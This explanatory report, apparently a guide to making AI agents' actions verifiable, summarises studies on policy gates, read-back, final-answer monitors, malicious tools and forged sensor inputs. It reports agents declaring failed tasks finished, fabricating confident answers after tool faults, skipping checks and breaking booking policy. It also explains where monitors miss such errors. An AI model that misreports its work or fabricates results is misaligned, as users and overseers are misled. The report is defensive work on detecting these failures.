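| Does a second route agree? | 8.6 °C when a separate thermometer shows 5.2 °C | An error that affects both thermometers |
| Do the rules allow the action? | An order to destroy stock after one hour when the limit is four | A permitted order that rests on a false reading |

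The limits should depend on the action. A reading from 20 minutes ago may be recent enough for changing the thermostat, but the agent should take a new one just before it orders the stock destroyed. Limits on plausible readings can also cover how fast they change. A refrigerator full of vaccine doesn't warm by 10 °C in ten minutes, so a jump of that size suggests a fault even if each value is possible on its own.

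The way an agent refers to an object determines whether software can check the object's identity. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested this with 640 edits to 224 code files. When edits identified the lines to replace by number and the file had shifted by one line, 99.1% changed the wrong lines without producing an error. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace either found it or failed with a message. Edits that named a function changed the wrong one 12.7% of the time, even when the file had not changed, because some functions shared a name.

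An order to destroy "everything on shelf 2" is riskier than an order to destroy "40 doses of lot K417". If someone has rearranged the shelves, the first order destroys the wrong vaccine, while the second fails because lot K417 is not there.

Althoubi also tested a checker on 9,930 commands for 482 programs. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands but flagged 10% of valid ones. Two of its three tests, which checked whether the program exists and whether the command is well formed, caught half of the invalid commands. The third test, which compared the command's options with an incomplete list taken from the program's help text, produced all the false alarms. Althoubi therefore recommends that exact tests block an action and uncertain ones only produce a warning.

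Althoubi's most cautious editing program, which refused whenever a match was uncertain, made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials. But it completed only 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for a program that accepted approximate matches. The errors tested were artificial, and the study included only 51 commands and edits from a real model, all of them valid, so it doesn't show how many of an agent's real mistakes such checks would catch. The checks also can't detect a valid command that does the wrong thing.

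### Rules enforced in code

A rule in an agent's instructions works only if the agent applies it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) examines failures to do so in the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where the booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. When GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, worked on these tasks, 78% of the observed failures left the bookings in a wrong state without any error message.

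The researchers then added four gates, short programs that run before the tool does. A gate compares the proposed call with the booking database and lets it through or rejects it with a reason. The gates use no language model, so the same call on the same data always gets the same outcome.

With the gates, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% in 250 runs, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repetition with 750 runs. On tasks where a gate blocked something, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other tasks, the rise from 46.7% to 51.7% could be due to chance. The agent also became more consistent, since the chance of solving a task five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%.

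In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates solved it in all 16 runs and agents without them in at most 1 of 16, because the gate checked the booking instead of relying on the customer's claims.

The researchers compared each blocked call with a correct solution of the task to see whether the gate had been right:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Rightly blocked |
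|---|---|---|
| Is the booking eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 161 |
| Has the agent read the record that it wants to change? | 90 | 70 |
| Does the baggage change follow the rules? | 42 | 2 |
| Does the call leave the number of passengers unchanged? | 9 | 9 |

Only 5% of the baggage gate's decisions to block a call were right. The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. A faulty gate will make the same mistake every time, so builders need to test gates as carefully as they test agents. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a similar system, also distinguishes consistent verdicts from correct ones, and recommends test cases from people who did not write the rules.

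Gates are useful only where the tools don't already enforce the rules. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, where the tools mostly enforce them, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates. The drop could be chance, but one gate had a bug that blocked corrected requests. If a builder controls the tool, putting the rule in the tool is simpler.

The results for newer models are less certain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same gates, but Reddy and colleagues have not repeated that test. They also wrote the gates for the same tasks they tested them on, and they didn't try stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt. Part of the gain may come from telling the agent why an action was blocked rather than from blocking it.

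Writing gates by hand is slow when a policy is long. *NOMOS* (2026) translates written policies into gates automatically. In its tests, an unprotected agent with a 26-billion-parameter model broke the policy in 36.8% of the calls that changed something, even when one clause was read leniently. Neither approach works for rules that require judgment, such as whether a customer's reason is good enough. For the vaccine agent, a gate could refuse any order to destroy stock unless the record contains a manual reading from the last 30 minutes.

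### Reading back the result

Read-back means checking the state an action was meant to change, without relying on the action's own success message. After the vaccine agent sends the command for 4 °C, it can read the thermostat's current setting. It should also read the probes an hour later, because a broken compressor may leave the refrigerator warm even if the thermostat is set correctly. Reading the probes after one minute would reveal little, since the refrigerator would not have had time to cool.

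Agents often skip checks before and after an action. *Soteria* (2026), which describes a system that enforces rules requiring them, reports that Gemini 3 Flash broke at least one rule in 21 of 43 tasks when nothing enforced the rules. The most common violations were writing a file without looking at the folder first or at the file afterwards. In one run, the agent only fetched some results and wrote them to a file, making neither check.

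In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 519 tasks on sites that copied the functions of seven kinds of website. The agents tried each task on a normal site and on one with a deliberate complication. In one type of complication, the site reported success but had not saved the change, so an agent that believed the message could leave the task unfinished. A user could discover the failure by looking at the page again.

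In one of these tasks, an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to a shop. It submitted the return, received the forged success response, and declared the task finished at its fifth step without checking the order status. On the normal site, the same agent completed the return.

The agents failed in 70% of the runs with a forged response, with rates from 62 to 94% depending on the model. They also failed in about 44% of all tasks on the normal sites, so the forged response did not cause all of these failures. Across every type of complication, 54 to 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed. People's success rate fell less, by 10 percentage points at the first attempt on a subset of 140 tasks, compared with an average of 23 points for the agents on the full set.

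Yin and colleagues suggest that agents reread the state of the site before they finish, but they base this on how agents failed and did not test the remedy. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) did test it, using tools that falsely reported success or failure. When three models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, could obtain independent evidence of the result, the share of wrong final claims fell by an average of 27.8 percentage points, though the benefit varied a lot between models. Wang triggered the false reports deliberately, so the figure does not show how much rereading would help in ordinary work, where such reports are rarer.

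### When no reply arrives

If a command times out, the agent does not know whether the tool carried it out. Wang points out that better reasoning can't solve this, because the agent sees the same timeout whether or not the command was carried out, and should retry only if it wasn't. The agent needs a way to see the actual state, or the tool has to make a second attempt harmless.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) combines the two. After a timeout, a program checks the state and reports that the action happened, that it did not happen, or that the state is still unclear. The agent tries again only if the action did not happen. The program needs to be able to report "unclear" because some systems take a while to show a change, and without that result an agent that checked too early would repeat an action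 that had worked.

Each request also carries an idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. The check has to cover the details of the result, because an invoice record, for example, may exist but have no amount.

The researchers tested this on two simulated office tasks, creating a customer account and recording an invoice. When faults were frequent, an agent that simply retried duplicated an action in 72% and 76% of runs. The checks reduced both figures to 20%, though each figure comes from only 25 runs. In a separate comparison, an agent that checked but never retried did about as well as one that checked and then retried, so most of the benefit probably came from not repeating actions blindly.

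Wang found that similar protections reduced duplicated actions by 56.9 percentage points. He also tested tools that reject a change if the record or the agent's permission has changed in the meantime, and these reduced unsafe changes by 50 percentage points.

The vaccine agent can avoid some of this trouble by choosing commands that are safe to repeat. Sending "set to 4 °C" twice leaves the refrigerator at the same setting as sending it once, whereas sending "lower by one degree" twice makes the vaccine colder than the agent intended.

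### A monitor for final answers

An agent can also pass a false result to a person without changing anything itself. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, whose agents often gave confident false answers after a tool fault, tested a monitor against this. Once an error has appeared, a stronger model reviews each step and can send the agent advice up to five times. When the agent submits its final answer, the monitor applies four checks:

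1. A program extracts the main values from the answer and looks for them in the tool results. If none of them appears there, it rejects the answer.
2. If the answer contains no value that a program can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
3. If the task asks for a sum, average or count, a program recalculates it from the data that the agent retrieved, and rejects the answer if the two differ. This check runs before the first one can reject anything, because a correct total need not appear in any tool result.
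4. A language model judges whether the answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

An agent whose answer the monitor rejects gets the reason and can submit a revised answer once.

An early version asked a language model whether the answer was made up. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of right ones. The model had neither the correct answer nor a way to verify the one it was given. In the later version, programs compare the numbers with the tool results, and the model judges only whether the answer fits the question, which it can do from the text.

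*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* reports these results for 2,100 runs with a fault in each condition:

| | No monitor | Monitor without the fourth check | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Confident false answer | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |

Reviewing the steps added an average of 6.4 model calls per run, compared with the agent's own 11 steps. That is about 60 extra calls for each additional correct answer. The four final checks add at most one call per run. Since the reviewing model was stronger than any of the agents, some of the gain may come from its advice rather than from the checks.

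The monitor's effect varied between agents. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it lowered the rate of false answers by 6.9 percentage points but also lowered the rate of correct answers by 5.7 points. The recalculation was sometimes based on a misreading of the task, which led the monitor to reject correct answers.

False answers after partial data fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 runs the monitor never acted, because partial data produce no error message. An answer based on partial data also passes the first and third checks, because its values match the data the agent received. If the stock database returns 50 of 80 records, the monitor's recalculated total will agree with the agent's wrong one. The database could send the total number of records with its reply, so that a program can compare 50 with 80.

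### Code, a second model or a person

The same division of work is useful for other checks:

| Checker | What it can see | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Anything with an exact test, such as units, dates, limits and totals | Meaning, and cases that its author did not foresee |
| A second model | Text that needs interpretation, such as whether a leaflet is about this vaccine | Facts that neither model has, and mistakes that both models make |
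| A person | The refrigerator itself, and things that nobody recorded, such as a power cut yesterday | Whatever the agent's summary leaves out, and rare errors among many false alarms |

Checks written in code are fast enough to run before every action. Althoubi's command checker typically took less than three milliseconds once it had read a program's help text. The pharmacist's time is much scarcer, so a builder should save it for decisions such as whether to destroy the stock.

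As with probes, a second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. A pharmacist who approves whatever the program has marked "all checks passed", for example, adds no protection.

### Staged and reversible actions

An agent can often split a drastic action so that the irreversible part comes last. After a single alarm, the agent can have the stock locked away and prepare the order, listing the lots and the number of doses. The software can hold the order until the pharmacist has measured the temperature.

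The situation may change between the check and the action. If the pharmacist approves the order at 07:00 and a colleague puts a fresh delivery on the shelf at 07:10, an order at 07:15 to destroy everything on the shelf would destroy good vaccine. The software should therefore carry out the order only if the list of lots still matches the one she approved. An approval should also expire, so that the agent can't use it the next day.

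Trying an action on a small part first has a similar effect. The Gemini agent that lost a user's files could have copied one file into the new folder, confirmed that it was there under its own name, and then copied the rest. If it had deleted the originals only after counting the copies, the user would have lost no files even though the folder was missing.

Being able to undo an action helps only if someone notices that it went wrong. Althoubi points out that systems that restore an earlier state after an error do nothing when a failure produces no error. The agent should therefore save a record of the old thermostat setting, or a copy of the original files, at least until a read-back confirms the result. Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending a message that patients have already read.

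### When a check fails or cannot be made

A failed check is evidence that something is wrong, but a check that nobody could make isn't evidence either way. If the manual reading shows 5.2 °C, the agent should cancel the order to destroy the stock and report probe A as possibly faulty. If the pharmacist doesn't answer the phone, the alarm is still 32% likely to be real, so the stock should stay locked away.

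The checking program can also crash. Reddy and colleagues designed their gates to let a call through when this happens. That keeps the agent working and is reasonable for a message or a small thermostat change, but the software should block an order to destroy stock until the gate works again.

Stopping can be unsafe. If an agent stops moving files, they stay where they are, but a warm refrigerator keeps getting warmer while an agent waits. The builder therefore needs to choose a fallback for each action in advance. For the refrigerator, the agent could lock the stock away, leave the thermostat at its last confirmed setting and call the pharmacist, then her deputy if she hasn't answered after 15 minutes. No fallback should destroy the stock just because nobody has replied.

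An agent may also get stuck after a check rejects its action. In one of the airline tasks, the agent kept repeating a forbidden request that a gate blocked each time, and it failed the task in all five runs. A limit on attempts would have ended this sooner. If one revised attempt also fails, the agent can tell the user which check it failed, what it has already changed and what it has left undone.

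Tests should count a refusal or a safe stop as correct when the task's rules require it, as Wang does. If a test counted every unfinished task as a failure, an agent that destroyed the stock because of a single alarm could score higher than one that locked it away and waited for the pharmacist.

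## Protecting inputs against deliberate falsification

Most of the methods described so far treat errors as accidental. Someone who falsifies an input chooses which value is wrong, when it is wrong, and in how many sources.

When someone may be falsifying a source deliberately, its good record is weak evidence that the next value is correct. In the earlier example, 300 checks without an error put the upper bound on a source's error rate at 1%. That bound applies to answers picked at random. If an intruder left the stock database alone for months and then changed only the record for an expensive delivery, all 300 checks would have been correct and the answer about that delivery would still be wrong.

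Agreement between sources is also weaker evidence when someone may be falsifying them. Two independent alarms raised the probability of a warm refrigerator to 96%, but the second alarm adds almost no evidence if one person can set off both.

Range limits and tests for surprising readings are also much less useful against deliberate falsification, because someone who knows the limits can stay inside them. The filter in the earlier example accepted any reading within about 1.8 °C of its prediction. A person who wants to hide that a refrigerator is warm can report a steady 5 °C.

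Someone who falsifies an agent's inputs can also do so repeatedly. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compared agents that received tool feedback with the same agents working without it. Reliable feedback helped the agents, but persistently misleading feedback could make them perform worse than they did with no feedback.

The builder therefore can't estimate the probability of a deliberate error from a sample of past answers. It is safer to assume that a source will give false information at the worst moment and ask how much damage that would do. The builder can work this out from the existing dependency trace. If probe A alone can trigger the order to destroy the stock, anyone who controls probe A can have $20,000 of vaccine destroyed.

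### Tools that turn harmful at the last step

In *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied tools that seem to work normally while an agent tries them out and do harm only on a later, consequential call. They built 1,970 test episodes from tasks in five existing benchmarks. The dangerous episodes have matched safe controls, which use the same task and outward interface but still have a safeguard, such as a review step.

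Each episode contains three trial calls to an unfamiliar tool and one proposed final call. A defence receives the record and either executes or rejects the final call. The study therefore measures how well defences judge a proposed call, not how often agents would make one on their own.

| Defence | Dangerous calls executed | Safe calls rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ToolShield, GuardAgent and a language-model judge | 100% | 0% |
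| GPT-5.4 as judge | 22.2% | 80.4% |
| Simple text classifier, trained on such episodes | 9.1% | 17.7% |
| VISTA-Guard, best of six versions | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| VISTA-Guard, the other five | 4.6 to 9.6% | 10.6 to 40.4% |

The defences in the first row let everything through. Their designers built them for other threats, such as openly dangerous commands. GPT-5.4 stopped most of the dangerous calls, but only by rejecting most calls, dangerous or not.

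VISTA-Guard, the researchers' own method, counts warnings and inconsistencies in the trial calls, adds the details of the final call, and passes both to a language model trained on labelled episodes. Both inputs matter, since one version given only the details of the final call rejected 89% of the safe calls.

VISTA-Guard relies on traces left by a tool's earlier calls. In one published example, two of the three trial calls had already shown an inconsistency. If a tool behaved exactly like its safe counterpart until the final call, VISTA-Guard would have only that call to judge by.

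More trial calls helped in a small test of 170 episodes with unfamiliar kinds of tools. After one or two trial calls, GPT-5.4 accepted every call. After three, it blocked 56% of the dangerous calls and 29% of the safe ones, and the published scores for six trial calls imply rates of 89% and 27%. This again depends on the tool showing some sign of danger during the trial.

Even the best version would raise many false alarms in ordinary use. If one call in 100 were dangerous, only about 16% of its rejections would be correct. On unfamiliar tools, VISTA-Guard executed 2.4% of dangerous calls but rejected 25.5% of safe ones, so at the same rate of danger, under 4% of its rejections would be correct. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the episodes with unfamiliar tools are simpler than real attacks would be, and that they constructed all the episodes instead of collecting them from systems in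 use.

For the vaccine agent, a clean trial is therefore a poor reason to let a new tool control the thermostat. Narrow permissions and an independent read-back would limit the harm a malicious tool could do, even if nobody recognised it as malicious.

### Signatures, timestamps and attestation

A digital signature is extra data that a sender attaches to a message. Probe A would calculate it from the reading and a secret number, called a key, that only the probe holds. The agent would check the signature with a second number, which can be public. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), a paper on unreliable computer systems, requires that nobody else can produce the sender's signature and that everyone can check it. The first requirement can't be fully guaranteed, because a signature is only data and someone could guess it, but the designer can make the chance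 of a correct guess as small as they like.

A signature scheme that detects accidental errors may not prevent deliberate forgery. "The Byzantine Generals Problem", by Lamport and colleagues, describes a scheme in which the sender multiplies the message by a secret odd number and keeps the remainder after dividing by a power of two. Suppose the secret number is 77, the power of two is 1,024, and the probe sends 5.1 °C as 51. Since 51 × 77 = 3,927 = 3 × 1,024 + 855, the signature is 855. With much larger numbers, a faulty circuit would almost never produce a matching signature by chance. But an intruder who sees 51 and 855 can work out the 77 and sign any reading. The paper offers this scheme only for random malfunctions and refers to cryptography for signatures that, in practice, don't reveal the key to a malicious person.

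An intruder who can't forge a signature may still copy a signed message. A reading of 5.1 °C that the probe signed on Monday still has a valid signature on Tuesday. Lamport and colleagues recommend numbering the messages so that a repeated number exposes the copy. A timestamp inside the signed message serves much the same purpose and also lets the agent work out how old the reading is, provided the probe's clock is right.

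The agent can avoid depending on that clock by sending a fresh random number, called a nonce, with its request. The probe has to include the nonce in its signed reply, so it can't have signed the reply before the agent asked. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, describes this use of nonces. But a fresh signature doesn't prove that the measurement is fresh, because the probe's software could attach the new nonce to an old temperature reading.

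Hardware attestation guards against altered software. Typically, a protected part of the device records which program is running and signs that record. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* divides the work into three roles. The device, or attester, supplies evidence about itself. A verifier compares the evidence with a policy, such as a list of approved software versions. The relying party, here the vaccine agent, uses the result to decide whether to trust the device. A device that passes can still report wrong readings, because approved software can have a bug and the attached sensor can be out of calibration.

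Suppose the agent receives "5.1 °C, probe A, 03:10" and adds these protections one after another:

| Protection | What it shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The message came from the holder of probe A's key, and nobody has altered it | It is a copy of an old message |
| Timestamp or nonce as well | The signature is recent | Someone has replaced the probe's software |
| Attestation as well | The probe is running approved software | The probe is in a glass of cold water |

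In the last case, the reading is accurate for the water, which is at 5.1 °C, but the vaccine may be at 12 °C. A signature proves who sent a reading and that it arrived unaltered, but not where the probe is. A seal on the probe's mounting or a look inside the refrigerator would help establish that. So would the thermostat experiment from earlier, since a probe on the worktop will not get colder when the refrigerator does.

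### How many false sources a vote can survive

If an intruder may control some of the probes, the agent needs enough correct ones to outvote them. When up to f sources could be false, a voter that can be trusted to collect and count the readings needs 2f + 1 sources. The false sources may all report the same value, so at least f + 1 correct ones are needed to outvote them. With only 2f sources, the vote can be tied, and the voter cannot determine which half is correct. For temperatures, the voter can use the median, as before.

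The vaccine agent is such a voter, so its three probes can cope with one false probe if the honest probes are working. An honest probe that has jammed also counts toward f. Protection also depends on how many probes one person can falsify. If five probes report through the same computer, anyone who controls that computer can falsify all five, so they count as a single source.

More participants are needed when there is no trusted voter. Suppose several pharmacies hold doses from the same lot, and their agents must either all use it or all withdraw it. Agent A sends its decision to the others, and they tell one another what they heard. A false agent can tell different agents different things. Lamport and colleagues proved that, without signatures, 3f + 1 agents are necessary and sufficient to tolerate f false ones.

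Three agents cannot guarantee that the honest ones will agree if one of the three may be lying. Suppose B hears "withdraw" from A, while C claims that A said "use". Either C is lying about A's message or A sent two different messages, and B cannot tell which. B has to follow A if A is honest, and since A might be, B must withdraw the lot. By the same reasoning, C must use the lot if it hears "use" from A and B claims that A said "withdraw". If A is the liar and sends "withdraw" to B and "use" to C, both situations arise at once, so B withdraws the lot while C uses it.

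A fourth agent, D, solves this. B, C and D tell each other what A told them, and each follows the majority of the three values. If A is honest, at most one of the other agents lies, so each honest one has at least two correct values out of three. If A is the liar, the other three are honest and have the same three values, so they make the same decision.

The impossibility result for three agents extends to larger groups. If 3f agents could reach agreement despite f false ones, three agents could do so despite one false one, by each simulating f agents. Since three agents cannot do this, at least 3f + 1 agents are needed to cope with f false ones. Requiring only approximate agreement does not lower this minimum.

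With signed messages, three agents are enough to handle one liar. If A signs its messages, B and C can show each other what they received, and two contradictory messages with A's signature prove that A lied. B and C can then follow a rule fixed in advance, such as withdrawing the lot. Without signatures, the paper's method takes 9 messages for four agents, one of them a liar, and 156 for seven agents, two of them liars.

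All of this ensures that the honest agents agree, but they can still agree on a false value. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and they recommend using several separate devices for any important input.

### Satellite-navigation spoofing

Airline pilots now encounter falsified readings fairly often. A satellite-navigation receiver calculates an aircraft's position and the time from weak radio signals. Jamming drowns those signals out, while spoofing replaces them with counterfeits that make the receiver calculate a false position. Jamming usually causes an obvious failure. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency, calls spoofing the greater risk because crews may not notice it immediately. Civil flights are not the intended targets, according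 to CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), guidance from the air traffic control industry, but they fly over or near conflict zones where others interfere with the signals.

Nobody has a complete count of GPS interference with aircraft. IATA, the airlines' trade association, reports in *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) that GPS signal losses recorded by aircraft rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Signal losses are a poor measure of spoofing. Reported spoofing events rose by 193% compared with 2023, according to IATA data in AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*.

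Reports probably cover only a small share of spoofing incidents. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), from a group that campaigns on navigation security, quotes an Aviation Week article that says EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. The article adds that real occurrences are believed to be 50 times more frequent. ICAO's workshop slides, *GNSS Vulnerabilities Threats* (2026), offer some support. Each month from December 2025 to May 2026, pilots reported between 2.6% and 8.1% of the interference events that monitoring detected. If that share held everywhere, the true number would be 12 to 38 times the reported one. But the slides count jamming and spoofing together, and pilots may report the two at different rates.

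An aircraft's terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a map of the ground, so a false position can set off a "pull up" alert in open sky. EASA reports that some crews responded by climbing steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. Crews can't safely ignore these alerts, because a real one may leave only seconds to react. Problems can also continue after the aircraft leaves the affected area, and IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover from interference.

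The recommended cross-checks rely on other kinds of evidence. IATA advises crews to compare their position with ground radio beacons, the inertial navigation system (which tracks the aircraft's own movements), what they can see outside, and air traffic control. EASA also recommends checking the navigation system's estimate of its own uncertainty and comparing satellite time with another clock. It tells airlines to check before flying into an affected area that backups for broken equipment do not depend on satellite navigation. A second satellite receiver would be a poor backup because it would pick up the same counterfeit signals.

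Asking the controller for the aircraft's position is an independent check only if the controller has radar. Aircraft also broadcast their own position, and a spoofed aircraft may broadcast a false one. A controller who relied on the broadcast would repeat the error to the crew, much as the controller on the Lion Air flight did with the altitude.

EASA looks for spoofing in aircraft position broadcasts by checking for physically impossible movements. An aircraft that seems to move 100 km in ten seconds would be flying at 36,000 km/h, so at least one of the two positions must be wrong. The test misses false positions that change at a believable speed, which can only be detected by comparison with a position source that doesn't use the satellites.

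### What provenance records add

Signatures can protect a value at each step between the probe and the decision. Suppose probe A numbers its messages and signs each reading, the collecting program stores the reading with its signature, and the agent's summary lists the readings it used. An employee who left the door open overnight then changes 9.4 °C to 5.1 °C in the log. The changed entry no longer matches the probe's signature, and the pharmacist can see at which step the value changed. If the employee deletes the entry instead, a gap in the message numbers reveals the deletion.

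The record also lets the agent find the conclusions that relied on a falsified reading, as it does for accidental errors. But it covers readings only from the point when the probe sends them. If the employee moves the probe into cold water instead of editing the log, the log will match the probe's readings even though the vaccine is warm. People with proper access can also enter false values. If a pharmacist signs for 40 doses but takes six home, the record will still contain a valid entry for 40. An investigator can trace the entry to her by its signature, but by then the agent may have promised the missing doses to patients.

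Someone who steals probe A's key can sign readings that the probe never took. Keeping a copy of the log with another organisation protects the entries made before the theft, because the thief cannot rewrite that copy. If nobody knows when the theft happened, the pharmacist has to doubt every reading since the last time she knew the key was safe.
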